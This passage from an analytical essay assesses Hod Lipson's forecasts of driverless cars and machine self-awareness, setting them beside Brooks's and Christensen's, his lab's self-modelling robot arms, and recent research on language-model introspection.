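Lipson's forecasts compare well with most of the industry's. Henrik Christensen, a roboticist at the University of California San Diego, said in December 2016 that carmakers were all promising driverless cars "within five years", which means by the end of 2021. Rinehart (2024), in *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While*, recalls that General Motors promised to mass-produce cars without steering wheels or pedals by 2019 and Ford by 2021, but both missed their deadlines. Google's offshoot, rather than a carmaker, was running a driverless service by 2021, but it had few cars. Morgan Stanley's forecast that every car would be autonomous by 2026 has failed completely.

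Christensen's estimate for driverless cars, 10 to 15 years, was similar to Lipson's, but he added that "kids born today will never get to drive a car". Those children will turn 16 around the end of 2032. Even if every new American car were driverless from January 2027, about two-thirds of the cars on the road would still need a driver then.

Brooks is the more useful comparison because he published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has marked them every year since. Many take the form "no earlier than". He predicted that a restricted driverless taxi service would appear in a major US city no earlier than 2021, in ten such cities no earlier than 2025, and in 50 of the 100 biggest no earlier than 2028. The first prediction was correct if the suburbs of Phoenix don't count as a major city. The second was correct, as Waymo had only five cities in 2025. Brooks has already marked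 the third as correct because he doesn't think Waymo will grow from about ten cities to fifty in 2027.

Brooks was too cautious elsewhere. He predicted that a taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even within a limited area of one city, would arrive no earlier than 2032. Waymo arguably offers that now. Brooks judges his own predictions, which matters here because he still lists this one as open, and complains that a Waymo recently would not take him to his house and left him somewhere else.

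"No earlier than" is also a safer kind of forecast than Lipson's, because it can't fail if the event is late or never happens. When Brooks did set a latest date, predicting that a major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, he chose one he now thinks is in "grave danger". But he was closer than Lipson on the first services, and, unlike Lipson, he published a list of forecasts that anyone can check line by line.

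### Lipson after 2017

The accidents of 2018 did not make Lipson more cautious, at least at first. In the discussion with Ciocarlie, apparently that April, he said of driverless cars and robotics that "it's coming faster than even the experts think it's coming". His reason was that computers were improving exponentially, but he gave no new date.

He spoke to the collision repair industry again in the autumn of 2022, as the main speaker at the Fix Network conference in Quebec City. According to Collision Repair Mag, he said that "an AI could drive your car tomorrow", but that a human would still have to fix it when it broke down. He meant "tomorrow" figuratively, and supported the claim by saying that AI's accuracy at identifying objects had risen from 75% a decade earlier to more than the 95% that people achieve at first glance. That is real progress in perception, but a car that misread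 one object in twenty would not be safe, and a car must also decide what to do about the objects it recognizes. He also said that repair jobs would remain "for a long time", which was more reassuring than his 2016 statement that the body shop was going away.

He sounds more patient in the notes to an undated Stern Strategy Group podcast, *Can Artificial Intelligence Be Creative?*, last updated in November 2025. According to the notes, he said that truly driverless cars on the highways are still some time off because "they have to earn their place". He had used nearly the same words in the 2018 discussion, when he said that AI "has not earned its place in the physical world" while also insisting that driverless cars were coming fast, so the podcast remark may not be a retreat.

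## Self-awareness forecasts from 2016 to 2026: from "in my lifetime" to 2040

Lipson has been much less specific about self-aware machines than about driverless cars. In April 2016, he expected driverless cars "within a few years". That same month, he said of self-aware machines, "We definitely will get there," and asked only whether it would happen in his lifetime.

He was just as confident around 2018, in a short film that opened the World Science Festival discussion *Teach Your Robots Well*. "Will AI ever be sentient? To me, the answer is yes," he said. He expected "a very gradual process" and saw no reason for it to stop at the human level. At another festival event around the same time, *To Be or Not to Be Bionic*, he listed what would be hard for AI, in order: creativity, then the physical body, then sentience, including "real emotions". The order has held up so far, since AI that writes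 and paints arrived well before robots that can do a plumber's work.

His "leap of faith" remark to Quanta Magazine in July 2019 sounds more careful than his earlier ones. It is compatible with them, because it was about whether his lab's approach would reach the human level, not whether machines ever would. But he expects self-aware machines in large part because of that approach, so doubts about it should also weaken the forecast.

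In an October 2019 keynote at Teachers College, Columbia's school of education, Lipson said that machines still could not hold a real conversation, so they were no threat to teachers' jobs. He thought emotions and free will would come "when AI turns inward to think about itself". OpenAI released ChatGPT three years later, and in a subsequent talk at Columbia Business School, Lipson counted conversation among the things AI was now doing. His 2019 remark was fair for the machines of the day, but companies soon achieved conversation by training on enormous amounts of text, without first building the kind of self-model he was working on.

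A New York Times reporter visited Lipson's lab in October 2022 for an article that came out in January 2023 and was reprinted in Khaleej Times. By then Lipson was openly saying that he wanted to build conscious robots. He defined consciousness much as he had defined self-awareness, and thought that humans, rats and octopuses differ mainly in how far into the future they can imagine themselves. He said that a machine with consciousness "on par with a human" would "eclipse everything else we've done", but that for now "we're doing the cockroach version".

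### The year 2040

Lipson's speaking agency, Stern Strategy Group, quotes him on self-awareness in a profile last changed in December 2025. "It might take 10 years; it might take 100 years," he said, adding that he was surprised by how fast it was happening. The quotation is undated, but the profile mentions GPT-4, so at least some of the text is from 2023 or later. If he said it in 2023, the range runs from 2033 to 2123, and almost nothing that happens this century could prove him wrong.

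Singularity University, which runs courses and talks on new technology, says Lipson's talk will look at "Physical AI in 2030 and Self-aware AI in 2040". The description is undated, but it covers generative AI and cooperating AI agents, which suggests 2023 or later. It is unclear when Lipson first used these years. The interviews and talks from 2017 to 2026 covered here give no other year for self-awareness.

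A line in a talk description is weaker evidence than a quotation, and 2040 is far more precise than "10 years" or "100 years". The date still suggests an answer to the question Lipson asked in 2016, because he will turn 73 in 2040.

Lipson gave no year for machine self-awareness in *Why Great Labs Need Breadth*, a Lab to Market Leadership podcast apparently recorded in May 2026. He said the idea had gone from taboo to "not so crazy", that self-awareness was going to happen, and that people would soon be thinking about "machine psychology". He also said that every other day he thinks he has cracked self-awareness, and that "it doesn't mean much".

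### Six waves of AI

The two years belong to a scheme from Lipson's talks, in which AI develops in six waves. The fullest version is in Carleton University's *Categorizing AI from a Computer Science Perspective*, where Andrew Miles, a system administrator, summarised a 2023 keynote by Lipson. Miles wrote the summary with the help of generative AI and warns that any errors are his own, so the periods below are only a rough guide to what Lipson thinks.

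| Wave | What the AI does | Period in the 2023 summary | Year in the talk description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Follows instructions that experts write by hand | 1950s to 1980s | none |
| Prediction | Finds patterns in large sets of records, as in credit scoring | 1990s to 2000s | none |
| Perception | Recognises things in images, sound and video | 2010 to 2019 | none |
| Generation | Produces text, images and designs | late 2010s to 2020s | none |
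| Physical AI | Acts in the world through a robot or vehicle | 2010s onwards | 2030 |
| Self-aware AI | Models itself and imagines its own future | 2020s onwards | 2040 |

Each wave adds to the ones before it. At Columbia Business School, Lipson said that a driverless car uses rules for traffic, prediction for congestion and perception to detect pedestrians. He described generation as filling in blanks. Developers remove part of a text or design and train the AI to restore it. The larger the blank, the more the AI has to invent.

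The last two columns of the table differ by more than a decade, probably because they measure different things. Physical AI can't begin in 2030, because robotaxis have carried passengers since 2020. The Singularity University description treats autonomous cars as an existing achievement, but adds that robots have yet to make a substantial impact. So 2030 and 2040 are probably meant as the dates when each kind of AI becomes important. Each date may also stand for a whole decade, because a second talk on the same page is about physical AI "throughout the 2030s". If so, the forecast would still be right if self-aware AI arrived as late as 2049.

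Lipson has become much more optimistic about physical AI since he told the Columbia Business School audience that it was almost impossible for AI to become a plumber, electrician or dentist because of the energy it would need. A human brain runs on 20 watts, he said, while even basic AI needed two kilowatts to tell a cat from a dog. This argument was weak, because in the same talk he expected phone apps to detect skin cancer, and a phone uses far less power than that.

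In May 2026 Lipson told Lab to Market Leadership that "all the curves show" physical AI being solved in the early 2030s. He reasoned that the techniques behind language models also work for robots and mainly need more computing power. He granted that a robot may have to move a thousand muscles at once, that its mistakes are expensive, and that nobody can speed up real time. He also expected progress to vary by type of manual work, since construction differs from dentistry or folding laundry. But he said in the same conversation that work on the robot's body was "decades behind" work on AI, which is hard to reconcile with a solution in five to eight years.

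More computing power does not by itself give a robot the experience it needs. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, said at the World Science Festival that a car learning purely by trial and error would have to run off cliffs about 50,000 times before it worked out how not to.

Simulation is one way around this. Lipson told Quanta Magazine that a robot with a self-model could practise a new task internally for hours and then perform it without ever having tried it. If so, self-modelling is one of the tools for achieving physical AI, so it can't come ten years later. Lipson's order of the waves makes sense only if modest self-modelling comes with physical AI and the 2040 date refers to something much larger.

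### The lab's robots, 2019 to 2025

Lipson expects a little self-modelling to grow into a lot, so his lab's robots are a natural place to look for evidence.

*A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019) described a robot arm with four degrees of freedom, meaning it could move in four independent ways. Lipson and his student Robert Kwiatkowski gave it no knowledge of physics or of its own shape, whereas the starfish robot of 2006 had started with the laws of physics. The arm made about 1,000 random movements while the system recorded the path of its tip. A neural network then learned from these recordings to predict where the tip would go. After less than 35 hours of training, its predictions were accurate to within about four centimetres. Because the arm started without prior knowledge, it needed more data than the starfish, which had needed only 16 movements.

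The researchers tested the self-model by having the arm pick up objects and drop them into a container. The arm succeeded every time when it could correct its position between steps, but only 44% of the time when it relied on the self-model alone, with no feedback. Kwiatkowski compared the task without feedback to picking up a glass of water with your eyes closed. The 44% is the more informative result because Lipson defines self-awareness partly by how far ahead a machine can simulate itself, and the self-model failed more than half the time even over one short task.

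To imitate damage, they replaced one of the arm's parts with a deformed one. The tip then ended up 16 centimetres from where it should have been, instead of within four, and the size of the error showed that something had changed. The program corrected the old self-model instead of starting again, and needed only about 10% as much new movement. The arm could then resume work with little loss of performance.

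Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022) describes the next arm, which watched itself through five surrounding video cameras as it moved freely for about three hours. The 2019 system had tracked only the arm's tip, but this one learned how much space the whole arm would fill after any given command, so it could plan a path around an obstacle. The self-model was accurate to about 1% of the arm's workspace. Lipson described its visual display as "a sort of gently flickering cloud" that followed the arm as it moved. He called this kind of self-awareness "trivial compared to that of humans".

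In February 2025, Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Lipson published a new method in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that needed only one ordinary camera. According to Columbia Engineering's *Robots and the Search for Universal Intelligence*, three neural networks worked out the robot's three-dimensional movement from a short two-dimensional video clip. The system could also detect a bend in an arm and adjust the robot's movements. The researchers call this "kinematic self-awareness", kinematics being the geometry of motion.

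Over six years, the self-models came to cover the whole body, and the equipment needed to learn them became much simpler. This is useful for a factory robot or a vacuum cleaner that has bumped into the furniture. But it doesn't help much in judging the 2040 forecast or provide a trend to extend to that date, because the forecast depends on machines looking much further ahead and modelling their own thinking. Kwiatkowski and Lipson were already exploring in 2019 whether robots could model their own minds, but all three of these projects were about bodies. The two-controller robot of 2011 was more ambitious in that respect than any of them.

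### "A bit like cheating"

The starfish robot was already slightly self-aware by Lipson's definition, so the 2040 forecast must refer to a much higher degree of self-awareness. The talk description does not specify what degree.

The Carleton University summary links the self-aware wave to artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Self-awareness is different, because a machine could do a person's job without modelling itself well, or model itself perfectly and be good at nothing else. If 2040 is a forecast for general intelligence, the progress of language models since 2023 makes it look too late.

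Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who appeared with Lipson at the World Science Festival, considers subjective experience to be what counts. He imagined someone who had copied their mind into a robot and was about to switch off their biological body. That person would badly want to know whether the robot felt anything or was "just a mindless zombie".

When a Google engineer said in the summer of 2022 that the company's chatbot, LaMDA, was conscious, Lipson disagreed. Khaleej Times reports that he said it was processing "a code that is written to complete a task" and was not self-aware. "It's a bit like cheating," he said. He had good reason to distrust first impressions, because he had noticed in his lab that people see intelligence and emotions in an object if it has googly eyes stuck on it. But his own robot arms also run code written to complete a task. His definition depends on whether a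 chatbot has a model of itself that it can use to predict what it will do, which researchers can test.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained language models to predict their own responses to hypothetical prompts, and trained other models to make the same predictions from records of the first models' behaviour. The first models predicted their own responses better than the other models did, which suggests that they used information the records did not contain. The method worked only on simple tasks.

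Jack Lindsey of Anthropic looked for a more direct kind of self-knowledge in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He identified the pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added that pattern while the model was doing something else and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings. It sometimes did so before the concept had affected its writing, so in those cases it could not have inferred the answer from its own text.

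These abilities are small and unreliable, but so was the arm's, at 44%. If a robot that predicts its own movements is slightly self-aware by Lipson's definition, a language model that predicts its own answers seems to be too. He could reply that a robot has a clear physical boundary, but that boundary only makes robots easier to study.

Other roboticists have different criteria for self-awareness. Antonio Chella, of the University of Palermo, believes that consciousness can't exist without language. He builds robots that reason to themselves in an internal monologue, and one of them has recognised itself in a mirror, a well-known test of self-consciousness in animals. Josh Bongard, Lipson's co-author on the starfish robot, thinks consciousness is essentially bodily. His creations include xenobots, programmable machines made entirely of frog cells. Chatbots have the language that Chella considers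 necessary and Lipson's robot arms lack, but on Bongard's view the arms are closer to consciousness than any chatbot. For everyone to accept a machine as self-aware in 2040, it would probably have to meet Chella's, Bongard's and Lipson's criteria, and Tegmark might still not be convinced.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, of the University of California, Riverside, expects people to build a robot that many consider conscious before anyone agrees on the criteria for consciousness. He told the same reporter that engineers should therefore make only machines that clearly matter morally or clearly don't, and nothing in between. Lipson can't follow that advice if he is right that self-awareness comes by degrees, because his machines would have to pass through the middle on the way from a cockroach's self-awareness to a human's. Lipson said he was worried about the risks but thought the benefits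 outweighed them.
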